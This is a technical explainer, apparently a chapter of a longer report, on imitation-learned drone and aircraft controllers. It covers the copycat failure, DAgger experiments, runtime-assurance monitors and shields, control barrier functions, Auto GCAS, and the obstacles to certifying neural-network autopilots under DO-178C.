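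Lee replaced one of these inputs at a time with the same input from a different moment and measured how much the policy's command changed. The expert's correct commands for two such moments typically differed by 1.13 metres per second. When Lee swapped the last command, the policy's new command changed by 0.85 metres per second and came close to the correct command for the other moment. Swapping the image or the waypoint changed the policy's command by only 0.01 metres per second, so on the expert's flights its commands barely depended on the trees or on where it was supposed to go.

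Repeating the last command works on the recordings because the policy makes about 30 decisions a second and the expert's command barely changes between them. In flight, the last command comes from the policy itself. If it is slightly too far left, the next one will be too, and nothing corrects the error. Researchers call this the copycat problem.

Removing the last command from the policy's inputs didn't solve the problem. The policy instead copied the drone's measured velocity, which contains much the same information, and crashed in 70% of its missions.

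The average error on recorded flights can't reveal this fault, but Lee's swap test found it without any flights. It would be sensible to run this test on any policy that takes its own past commands or speed as input before it flies an aircraft.

### What DAgger fixed and what it didn't

Lee then ran three rounds of DAgger with 201 missions in each. The policy flew until a check found a problem, such as a tree too close ahead, an altitude below 0.8 metres or a position more than 1.5 metres off the planned path. The expert then took over until the drone had been on track for two seconds. This keeps a training flight going after a mistake, but the policy experiences fewer of the mistake's consequences.

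With the expert's help, the share of successful missions rose from 73.6% in round one to 94.0% in round three. But the expert was flying for about half of round one and more than a third of round three, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the policy flies alone.

Lee had each policy fly 180 missions alone in 36 new forests. The policy trained on one round of DAgger completed 38 of them (21.1%), including 12 of the 60 missions that the cloned policy had failed. The policy trained on two rounds completed only 12.8%, and four policies trained on all three rounds completed between 11.1% and 15.6%. Lee trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the decline, but there was no sign that the later rounds helped.

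In the third round, Lee trained four policies to try to stop the copying. Lee withheld the last command from one, and both the last command and the velocity from another. A third was trained with both inputs hidden in half of the frames, and a fourth was trained more on moments when the expert changed its command. Withholding both inputs made the policy respond to the image and the waypoint. But its typical error on recorded flights was 0.31 metres per second, compared with 0.02 for the cloned policy, and it completed 13.3% of its missions, so copying was not the only problem.

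The policies also still made large errors in the situations they reached by themselves. In those situations, the first-round policy's command was typically off by 0.49 metres per second, and in about a quarter of the frames it pointed more than 45 degrees away from the expert's. The second-round policy did about as badly. DAgger's limit of $uT\varepsilon$ guarantees little when $\varepsilon$ stays this large, especially among trees, where $u$ is also large.

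One likely reason is that the expert had information the policy could not access. On its own flights, the expert almost always moved in a direction the camera could see. But when it labelled the situations the first-round policy had reached, 34% of its commands pointed outside the camera's view or to a spot with an invalid depth reading.

Suppose the drone has stopped in front of a tree, and the expert knows that the way round is clear on the left in one forest and on the right in another. If the camera shows only the trunk, the two images can look alike but need opposite commands. The policy receives only the current image, so it can't use earlier ones to choose a side, and more expert labels for such images don't solve this.

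### Adding a shield

Lee next left the policies unchanged and added a runtime shield, a conventional program that checks each command and can change or replace it. The shield stores the positions of obstacles the camera has seen for 15 seconds, so it can still account for a tree that has passed out of view. It removes the part of a command that would take the drone too quickly towards a stored obstacle, and it limits the speed to 0.7 metres per second in most directions the camera can't see. If the drone comes within 0.45 metres of a stored obstacle, the shield backs it up along the path it came by and then turns it towards the next waypoint.

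The table shows what happened when the first-round DAgger policy flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield.

| Outcome | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 38 (21.1%) | 94 (52.2%) |
| Crash | 130 (72.2%) | 40 (22.2%) |
| Ran out of time | 5 (2.8%) | 42 (23.3%) |
| Other failure | 7 (3.9%) | 4 (2.2%) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The shield also raised the success rates of the other five DAgger policies by 30.0 to 34.4 percentage points. It helped the first-round policy most in the densest forests, where successes rose from 4 to 28 out of 60.

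In many missions, the shield prevented a crash but the drone still didn't reach its destination. When a mission ran out of time, the drone had typically reached 71% of its waypoints, but it flew slowly and the shield kept interrupting it. Running out of time is much better than crashing, provided the drone has enough battery left to land somewhere safe.

The shield could also cause crashes. Lee tried an early version on 36 missions, and the shield was flying the drone in 10 of the 11 crashes. It often moved the drone sideways or backwards into trees that the camera couldn't see. The revised version completed 20 of the 36 missions, up from 12, but the shield was still flying the drone in 7 of the 9 crashes. Some of those flights might have crashed anyway, since the shield takes over when the drone is already in trouble. Even so, engineers need to test the shield's manoeuvres as thoroughly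 as the policy's.

The drone already had a warning system, but it had almost no effect. Five small networks predicted how the drone's internal summary of the camera image would change, and the drone braked if their predictions differed too much. In a separate set of 36 flights without the shield, there were 27 crashes, and the warning system was not active in the last second before any of them. All five networks relied on the same image-processing network, so if that network represented an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one, the five predictions could match and all be wrong. Distribution shift is therefore hard to detect using only a learned system's own internal signals.

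The results in *Aero-VPA* have other limits. The trees stood still and there was no wind. With the shield, the drone averaged between 1.16 and 1.36 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Lee also revised the shield after seeing its results on 36 of the 180 test missions. On the other 144, the first-round policy succeeded 52.1% of the time, which is reassuring, but those missions used the same forests.

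The most important missing test would pair the shield with a simple program that just flies towards the next waypoint. With the shield, all six policies succeeded in 42.8% to 52.2% of missions, although they had learned to rely on different inputs. The shield may therefore account for most of the success, and the learned policy might add little. Lee lists this test as future work. Until someone runs it, the study is better evidence for the shield than for imitation learning. A crash in more than one mission in five is also too many for either to be used near people.

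### Copying a better-informed expert in real flight

An expert that knows more than the policy isn't always a problem. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, used such an expert to train a real drone to fly through narrow gaps. The drone was 38 centimetres wide and 10 high, and the gap was 60 wide and 20 high, leaving 5 centimetres above and below. When the gap was tilted, the drone had to roll to the same angle to pass through.

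The training had two stages, both in simulation. In the first, an expert policy learned by reinforcement learning, with exact information about the drone's velocity and the position of the gap's edges. In the second, a student policy learned through DAgger to give the same commands with less information. It received the drone's roll and pitch angles, its own previous command, and a simplified camera image showing only the gap's frame. The student then ran on the real drone without further training.

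The student got through in 29 of 30 attempts when the gap was tilted sideways by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 at steeper angles. A separate policy for gaps tilted forwards or backwards succeeded in all 15 attempts at 30 degrees, 12 of 15 at 45 and 11 of 15 at 60. The drone could also follow a gap that someone was moving by hand, although the frames had never moved in training. Lee mentions a similar earlier success by Loquercio and colleagues, who trained a drone with a depth camera to copy a better-informed planner. Their drone flew far faster than Lee's.

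Like Lee's policies, Wu and colleagues' student learned through DAgger from an expert with extra information and received its own last command as input. But its training differed in three ways that probably helped.

Wu and colleagues applied random forces to the simulated drone, each lasting for tens of simulation steps, partly to make the student use the camera. A policy that repeats its previous command will miss the gap after such a push. When they trained students without these forces and tested them on a real drone with artificial camera images, success fell significantly for gaps tilted by 60 or 80 degrees. Leaving out random changes in how strongly the drone responded to commands had a similar effect. The expert was much less sensitive to either omission because it didn't have to estimate its position and speed from images.

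The expert also learned to fly in a way that the student could copy. During reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for keeping the gap in view, so the student could usually infer from its own camera the information the expert used. Lee's planner, by contrast, worked from a complete map of the trees, whether or not the way through was in the camera's view. Before training a policy, engineers can check how often the expert's action depends on something the policy's sensors can't detect. If that happens often, they should change the expert or add a sensor before they collect more data.

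Finally, the student's network had a memory that carried information from one image to the next. This let it estimate the drone's speed and continue when the gap left the camera's view just before the drone went through. In Lee's system, only the shield kept information from earlier images.

The task was also much shorter, so it involved fewer decisions in which errors could build up. Wu and colleagues' drone started a few metres from a single gap, whereas Lee's successful missions with the shield typically lasted 83 seconds. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered, and only the random forces and responses were tested directly.

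Most of the real gaps had brightly lit frames, which made them easy to see in the image. When Wu and colleagues used an unlit frame and detected it with a network, the drone still got through in most attempts from 2 to 4 metres away but failed more often from further back. Some policies that could fly through several gaps in a row in simulation failed on the real drone because the simulator didn't match it closely enough. Random forces make a policy less sensitive to such mismatches, but they don't cover every difference between simulation and reality.

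## Can a simpler trusted system keep a learned autopilot safe?

DAgger and random disturbances in training make a copied policy's mistakes rarer, but they can't rule them out. Engineers can instead assume that the policy will sometimes give dangerous commands, and add a trusted system that overrides those commands in time. This approach is called runtime assurance, and the shield in *Aero-VPA* is an example.

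An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft most of the time. A monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second. Just before the aircraft would reach a state it couldn't recover from, a switch passes control to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify. The switch also has a rule for when to give control back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the monitor doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so that controller could also be a human pilot.

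### The last moment to intervene

Suppose a four-rotor drone is flying straight at the edge of a no-fly zone at 20 metres per second (the numbers are illustrative). It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and half a second passes between the monitor's alarm and the start of braking. If $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the delay and $a$ the deceleration, the drone can stop in time only if its distance $d$ from the edge satisfies:

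$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The drone covers 10 metres during the delay and 50 while braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop. At 50 metres it hasn't broken any rule yet, but it can no longer avoid breaking one.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. The safe set is smaller and contains only states from which the backup can keep the aircraft within the rules from then on. Here, the safe set is every combination of distance and speed that satisfies the formula, and the backup must take over before the drone leaves it. A drone flying at 10 metres per second can get much closer, to 17.5 metres.

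The formula assumes that the drone holds its speed during the delay, but a faulty policy might be accelerating. If the drone accelerates at 4 metres per second squared for that half second, it reaches 22 metres per second and needs 71 metres to stop. If a tailwind also cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 91 metres. A monitor that waited until the drone was 60 metres from the zone would then let it fly 31 metres inside. The monitor has to assume the worst case, so it will often intervene earlier than necessary.

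Engineers often can't write down the safe set for an aircraft's full state, which includes its position, speed, attitude and rotation. Instead, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup taking over from the current state during the flight. The state is safe if the simulated aircraft stays within the rules and ends up in a condition it can hold, such as a hover. The simulation needs an accurate model of the aircraft, and the longer the recovery takes, the further off its prediction can be.

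If the policy regains control from the backup as soon as the drone is inside the safe set, it may head straight for the edge again, and control will switch back and forth between them. Many systems therefore keep the backup in charge until the danger has clearly passed.

### Changing the command instead of switching

A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a function $h$ of the aircraft's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The rule is that $h$ may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

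$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A filter compares each command with this rule. If the command breaks it, the filter finds the closest command that doesn't:

$$u_{\text{actual}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

For a drone that takes speed commands, $h$ can be the distance $d$ to the no-fly zone. The rule then limits the speed towards the zone to $\alpha d$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ per second, the drone may approach at up to 20 metres per second from 100 metres away, 10 from 50 metres and 2 from 10 metres. If the policy commands 15 metres per second towards the zone and 5 along its edge when the drone is 50 metres away, the filter reduces the 15 to 10 and leaves the 5 unchanged.

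With these numbers, the drone never has to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. But the filter starts slowing a fast drone at 100 metres, while the switch could start braking at 60, so the flight is smoother but takes somewhat longer. The filter also needs more computation than a switch, and an engineer must find a suitable $h$, which is hard for a complicated aircraft.

A copied policy can inherit some of this protection if its expert used such a filter. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) proved this under several conditions. The expert must keep an extra margin, and the training data must include examples close to every part of the safe set's edge. The policy must match the expert closely on those examples, and its commands mustn't change too sharply between nearby states. If these conditions hold,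 the vehicle may still cross the edge, but only by a limited amount that depends on the policy's errors.

The method worked in simulations of a pendulum and a car that a network controlled from images. Covering the edge with examples would be much harder for an aircraft. If twelve numbers describe a drone's state, the edge has eleven dimensions, and taking ten samples along each would require 100 billion examples. Filtering the commands in flight is therefore more practical.

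### ASTM F3269 and Auto GCAS

The standards organisation ASTM International described runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft in its 2017 standard F3269 and extended it to other aircraft in a 2021 revision. F3269 describes how to arrange a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around the untrusted controller, known in the standard as a "complex function". A company that uses the standard must still choose limits for its own aircraft and show that the recovery functions work.

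The best evidence from real flights comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover immediately. When that path reaches the buffer above the terrain on a digital map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

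In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the pages date from different times. Either figure is strong evidence that automatic recovery saves lives. The system's failure rate can't be calculated from these counts, because they leave out any crashes it should have prevented but didn't. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions.

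Preventing collisions was the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. That order makes sense because pilots can disable the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off, leaving them with no protection.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out what counts as unnecessary. The designers concluded that the system wouldn't annoy pilots if it waited to act until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery became impossible. The student was falling fast enough to cover about 1,350 feet in that time.

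Auto GCAS is less direct evidence about learned autopilots, because pilots try hard to avoid the ground and so rarely need the system. A learned policy flying in conditions outside its training data might need its backup many times in one flight.

### A test with a learned controller

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, put a monitor on an imitation-learned controller for a one-tenth-scale car, not an aircraft. The car raced around a track with one or two others, steered by a network that used camera images. The network had learned to copy a conventional controller that followed the middle of an empty track, so it had never had to avoid an obstacle in training.

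Twenty times a second, the monitor calculated every position the car could reach in the next second if it kept the same command. It enclosed these positions in a chain of slightly oversized boxes so that it wouldn't miss any. If a box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a backup controller took over. The network got control back only after 30 safe commands in a row, or 1.5 seconds.

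Musau and colleagues tested three controllers in simulation at three speeds, with and without obstacles. Each controller drove five one-minute runs in each of twelve settings, and the table shows the total number of runs with a collision.

| Controller | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Network copied from the path follower | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
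| Gap follower, which steers for the widest opening | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor prevented most of the network's collisions, but it made the gap follower worse. Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell for this controller too, but their own figures contradict this. All ten collisions happened at the lowest speed, 0.5 metres per second, in races against one other car. The backup drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so the other car, which drove at 0.5, may have hit it from behind. Slowing down isn't always safe in traffic, for aircraft as well as cars.

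The remaining collisions also reveal two gaps in the system. The calculation of reachable positions comes with a mathematical guarantee, but nobody had verified the backup. The monitor also checked whether the current command would cause a collision within a second, not whether the backup could still prevent one, so by the time it predicted a collision, it could be too late to stop. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by predicting the recovery maneuver. Musau and colleagues later eliminated all collisions by making the monitor look further ahead, but the backup then drove much more of the time.

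Uncertainty also reduced how often the network drove. When the monitor had an exact model of the car and its exact position, the network drove 80% of the time. When the model's parameters could be off by 30%, the boxes grew and the network drove only 45% of the time. With 45% parameter uncertainty and a position estimated from sensors, it drove less than 2% of the time.

An aircraft could use the same kind of monitor, because the method requires a model of the vehicle, not the network. But one second was enough for the car only because it could stop within that time. A drone that brakes from 20 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds to stop, plus the delay, and wind makes its path harder to predict. The boxes would be much larger, so the backup would fly the drone more often.

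### Adding a controller that absorbs disturbances

A trusted controller can also run continuously alongside a learned policy. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) proposed a two-layer system called Distributionally Robust Imitation Policy (DRIP). The upper layer is a policy trained to resist the effects of its own errors, and the lower layer corrects for wind and for mistakes in the aircraft model.

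The upper layer's training method, Taylor Series Imitation Learning, makes the policy match both the expert's actions and how they change with position. Suppose an expert flies along a line and turns 2 degrees right for every metre it is left of the line. On the line, the expert doesn't turn, so a policy that never turns would match those recordings perfectly but wouldn't correct a drift. Matching the rate of change, 2 degrees per metre here, teaches the policy to return to the line without examples from off it. A computer program can supply that rate, but a human pilot's recordings don't contain it directly.

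The lower layer, which needs no training, uses a model to predict how the aircraft should move and compares the prediction with what the sensors measure. If the aircraft is drifting right more than the model predicts, something such as a crosswind must be pushing it, and the controller adds a command to the left. A filter smooths these corrections.

The guarantee concerns the gap between where the aircraft goes and where the expert would have gone without disturbances. Gahlawat and colleagues split it into the gap caused by the policy's errors and the gap caused by everything else. They then proved a limit for each:

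$$\text{total gap} \le \rho_{\text{policy}} + \rho_{\text{disturbance}}$$

The first limit shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, and holds with a probability the engineer chooses. The second doesn't depend on the amount of data.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Flights that start in different places must converge when the expert flies the modelled aircraft. Engineers must know in advance how large disturbances and modelling errors can get. The model must be accurate along the expert's recorded flights, and both policies must respond smoothly to changes in the aircraft's state. The full result, under the paper's current method, covers only the gap to expert flights that start from the recorded starting points.

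The total gap is also an average over flights. If 99 flights in 100 stay within a metre of the expert's path and one ends up 100 metres away, the average gap is still under 2 metres. The paper gives a second limit that holds with high probability, but only for the gap caused by disturbances.

The only test was a simulation of an artificial system with four state variables, not an aircraft. The policy learned from 20 demonstrations and then ran 100 times. The system became unstable with disturbances and no lower layer, but the gap stayed small with both layers. The simulation is a reasonable check of the mathematics but provides little evidence about flight.

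DRIP also doesn't monitor the policy. If the policy steers towards a tree, the lower layer helps keep the aircraft on that course, even in a crosswind. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (July 2026) addressed part of this problem. They trained the policy to match the expert in a region around the recorded path as well as on it, and added a penalty whenever the policy's next step would come too close to a forbidden area.

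The required margin depends on $\rho$, a limit on how far disturbances can push the aircraft from its predicted state. With $n$ straight boundaries and an accepted risk $\delta$ of crossing one, it is:

$$\text{margin} = \rho\sqrt{n/\delta}$$

For two boundaries and a 5% risk, the margin is 6.3 times $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 5 centimetres, the policy should keep 32 centimetres away.

In simulation, a drone had to fly a circle that just touched two forbidden areas. The older policy entered them even without disturbances, and still did in disturbed flight with the lower layer added. Only the new policy stayed out, by leaving the circle near the boundaries. But Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose $\rho$ by experiment instead of calculating it, and a penalty in training discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so a barrier function filter would still be useful in flight.

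### Does only the trusted part need certification?

Runtime assurance seems to offer a way to avoid certifying a neural network. If the monitor, switch and backup always keep the aircraft in its safe set, no command from the policy can cause an accident, though a bad policy could still ruin the mission. An aviation authority would then need to certify only the trusted parts, and the company could retrain the policy without repeating the certification.

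Someone still has to check the monitor, but that is easier than checking the policy because the monitor has to recognise danger and doesn't have to fly the mission well. Engineers can also verify each part separately, as long as they write down what each part requires of the others. For example, the monitor may raise the alarm in time only if the measured position is correct to within 3 metres.

Those assumptions are a weak point if the monitor gets its information from a learned system. Suppose a camera network fails to detect a power line. The monitor then calculates a safe set without accounting for the line, and lets the policy fly the aircraft into it. The monitor works as designed, but the aircraft's safety depends on a network that nobody has certified.

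The usual reply is to give the monitor its own conventional data sources. Auto GCAS uses navigation data and a terrain map, and a drone's monitor could use satellite positioning and published airspace limits. The monitor also needs checks on those sources. For example, Hobbs and colleagues say a faulty navigation unit mustn't cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Conventional sources work well for mountains and no-fly zones, but not for a new crane, a person on the landing area or an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position. For those hazards, the company would have to add a trusted sensor such as radar, keep the aircraft away from places where they occur, or certify the learned detector after all.

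The argument also depends on there being a safe backup. A car can stop, and a four-rotor drone can hover until its battery runs low. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so a common backup is to circle. A small aeroplane flying at 25 metres per second in a 45-degree bank turns with a radius of about 64 metres. If it takes a second to roll into the turn, it must start at least 89 metres from a wall ahead. The whole circle, about 127 metres across, must also be clear. A wind of 5 metres per second would carry the aeroplane 80 metres downwind on each lap unless the backup corrected for it.

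The monitor can keep such a circle always within reach and prevent the policy from entering a narrow valley without one. Landing is harder because, although an aircraft can break off an approach and climb away, it may not be able to do so close to the ground with little speed or a failed engine. Auto GCAS doesn't activate during landings or when the aircraft is too slow.

This is a serious problem for Baomar and Bentley's system, a learned autopilot meant to land in winds too strong for conventional ones. If a trusted backup could land in those winds, there would be little need for the learned autopilot. If it can't, the backup is useful only while the aircraft can still climb away, and the last seconds of the landing depend on the learned autopilot. A regulator would have to certify the learned autopilot for those seconds or forbid the landing.

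A monitor that intervenes too often can keep the aircraft from doing its job. In the extreme case, it could prevent every crash by never letting the policy fly. Frequent interruptions, like the shield's in *Aero-VPA*, can also create a safety problem, since a delivery drone may run out of battery over a town before it completes its mission.

The quality of the policy affects safety even when the mission succeeds, because no backup works every time. The accident rate is roughly the rate of interventions multiplied by the chance that an intervention fails. Suppose a backup works 98% of the time, the figure for Auto GCAS. If the aircraft needs the backup once in 10,000 flight hours, the backup fails about once in 500,000 hours, but if a poor policy needs it ten times an hour, it fails about once every five hours. Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some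 confidence in the untrusted controller.

A weaker form of the argument can still hold, in which the authority fully certifies the trusted parts and limits how often they may have to intervene. Suppose the limit is one intervention per 100 flight hours, and the backup fails once in 100,000 interventions. The accident rate is then one in 10 million flight hours, provided that whatever upsets the policy, such as a violent gust, doesn't also make the backup more likely to fail.

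A company could show with 95% confidence that its policy meets the limit by flying about 300 hours without an intervention. Showing the accident rate directly would take about 30 million hours without an accident. The backup would need about 300,000 recoveries without a failure, so most would have to be simulated. The test team for Auto GCAS flew about 1,600 recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

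## Why do existing certification methods not fit these systems?

Aviation authorities approve flight software mainly on evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and tested it. The monitor and backup controller in a runtime assurance system can go through this process. A learned policy fits it badly because nobody writes down what the policy should do in each situation. A planner that puts missions together in flight is also a poor fit, since nobody can list all its plans in advance.

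### From a hazard to a line of code

The process starts with a safety assessment, for which companies follow a guide called ARP4761. Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and rate how serious the effects would be. For large airliners, each severity class has a maximum failure rate. The class also largely determines the assurance level of the software involved, which sets how much evidence the company must produce.

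| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
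| None | No effect on safety | No limit | E |

Smaller aircraft have looser limits. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, the US limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a million flight hours.

Failure rates make sense for hardware because a manufacturer can run a hundred pumps until they wear out and calculate how often one fails. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in the code is there from the first flight but causes a failure only under certain conditions. Authorities therefore ask for evidence of careful development instead of a failure rate, and they expect more evidence at the higher levels. DO-178C, the main standard for flight software, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. Another standard, ARP4754, covers the whole system, including how engineers divide its functions between hardware and software and assign the levels.

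Suppose an aircraft must never extend its flaps above 200 knots (the numbers are illustrative). Engineers turn this into a software requirement, and then into a more detailed one, such as "compare the measured airspeed with 200 knots before every flap command". A programmer writes the code, and testers try it at 199, 200 and 201 knots and with a broken airspeed sensor. Reviewers then check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every line of code traces back to a requirement, so that they can find code that no requirement calls for.

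Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests run, which they call structural coverage. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the software extends the flaps only when the altitude is below 1,900 feet and the speed is below 200 knots, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the altitude condition false, and one with only the speed condition false. If some code never runs during the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

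### Why test flights can't do the job alone

A company that skipped this chain would have to fly an airliner for centuries to build a good enough safety record.

If failures happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of flying $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the company has to fly for so long that an aircraft with that rate would have only a 5% chance of avoiding failure:

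$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, $T$ is about 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that long. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

With a limit of one in a million, the company needs only 3 million hours. A thousand delivery drones flying eight hours a day could do that in just over a year, so flight experience could provide much of the safety evidence for small drones. But the drones would be flying over people before the company knew whether they were safe enough. Strictly, the company would also have to restart the count whenever it changed the software.

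Authorities already accept some systems whose performance varies from one flight to the next. One example is automatic landing under European rules (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024, *ML meets aerospace*). The chance of touching down within 60 metres of the runway threshold must be about one in a million, and a company can use 46 successful approaches as part of its evidence. But 46 successes in a row show, with 90% confidence, only that at least 95% of approaches succeed. Most of the evidence for the one-in-a-million requirement has to come from simulation, which the flights help to validate.

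That kind of simulation works for a conventional autopilot because engineers know its equations and have good models of aircraft and wind. They could also use it for one of Baomar and Bentley's small networks, which respond to quantities such as altitude error. If a network steers from camera images, the simulation must also reproduce what runways look like in rain, low sun and snow, and showing that it does this well enough is much harder.

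### Where a learned policy breaks the chain

Two reports concluded that traditional certification methods aren't enough by themselves for machine learning, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The first, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988, compares existing standards with the way engineers develop machine learning. SAE produced it with EUROCAE, a European standards body. The second, AVSI (2020), came from a research group whose project included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for helicopter and avionics manufacturers, which would benefit from a workable approval process, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

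The first problem is that a company can write a requirement such as "extend the flaps during the approach", but the policy learns the details from recordings. Baomar and Bentley's flaps network, for example, ignores airspeed. A reviewer would probably notice if a list of flap requirements left out the speed limit, but would see nothing wrong in recordings of a captain who extends the flaps at a safe speed every time.

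Traceability stops at the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Sever and colleagues' policy for agile manoeuvres had about 1.08 million of them. A reviewer can trace the code that multiplies and adds these numbers, and that code could meet every objective of DO-178C. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report by Honeywell and SRI International for NASA, points out that meeting them isn't sufficient, because the behaviour comes from the weights. Nobody can say which weight keeps the nose down after landing, or whether some weights produce unintended behaviour.

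Luettig and colleagues suggest that the training data could replace the detailed requirements. Reviewers could then check that the data include, for example, landings in crosswinds from both sides. This check would be useful, but two networks trained on the same data can still behave differently in a wind that the data don't include.

Structural coverage, which counts the lines of code that tests run, is even less useful. A network does much the same calculation for every input, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Researchers have tried counting which units become active instead, but Luettig and colleagues report that this doesn't work well either.

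Test results are also harder to generalize for a neural network than for conventional code. The flap code treats every speed below 200 knots the same way, so a test at 150 knots is good evidence about how it behaves at 151. Alves and colleagues note that changing a few pixels can change an image network's answer from "stop sign" to "birdcage", even though a person would see no difference. A correct answer for one photograph of a runway is therefore weaker evidence about the next photograph.

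Retraining makes much of the old evidence out of date. When a programmer changes one line of conventional code, engineers can work out which other parts it affects and repeat the tests for those parts. A round of DAgger can change every weight at once, and the new policy may be worse than the old one, as it seemed to be after the second round in *Aero-VPA*.

Redundancy, the usual protection against equipment failures, doesn't transfer easily to neural networks, because three copies of one network will all misread the same image. Suppose two different networks each miss 2% of obstacles. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only 0.04% of the time, but if fog causes all the errors, both could miss it up to 2% of the time. Engineers can train the networks on different data or give them different structures, but how to show that their errors are independent is still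 an open question. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) add that the aviation literature gives little guidance on how a system's architecture affects the work of proving it safe.

These problems are much smaller for a network with one or two inputs, because engineers can compare its output curve with a written requirement. Large networks that use images are the hardest to certify, but they can also do most of what conventional autopilots can't.

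### Are trained networks non-deterministic?

A neural network that has finished training usually produces the same output each time it receives the same input, because its weights are fixed. If two of the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and their inputs are 4 and 5, the weighted sum is 1 every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". Non-determinism is therefore usually the wrong explanation for why trained networks are difficult to certify, though it is a common one. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, for example, refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature of these algorithms".

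A network's weights usually start at random values, so training twice on the same recordings can produce two different networks. But the company installs the same network it tested.

The computer can also introduce small differences. Graphics processors do many additions at once and may not always do them in the same order, which can change the result because computers round. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the order of the calculations. Some policies also choose actions at random or keep learning during flight, but designers can switch both off.

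Percentages can also be misleading. A network that recognises the runway in 98% of images fails on particular images every time, rather than at random, so taking a second picture from almost the same place may not help. The 98% applies only if the images in flight resemble those in the test. In a snowy winter, the rate could fall to 80% without any change to the network.

A network's sensitivity to small changes in its input is a separate problem from non-determinism, although Luettig and colleagues list it as a form of non-determinism. Conventional code can also change its output abruptly, as the flap code does at 200 knots, but someone chose that threshold and wrote it down. With a network, engineers may not know where the abrupt changes are.

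### When no pilot can take over

Certification also relies on a pilot being able to take over from the autopilot. A conventional autopilot disconnects when it gets inconsistent sensor readings, and safety assessors generally consider this safe because a pilot takes over. Alves and colleagues studied airliners with fewer pilots, where the remaining pilot might be too busy with a cockpit fire to take over. Nobody can take over an unmanned aircraft if its data link is down.

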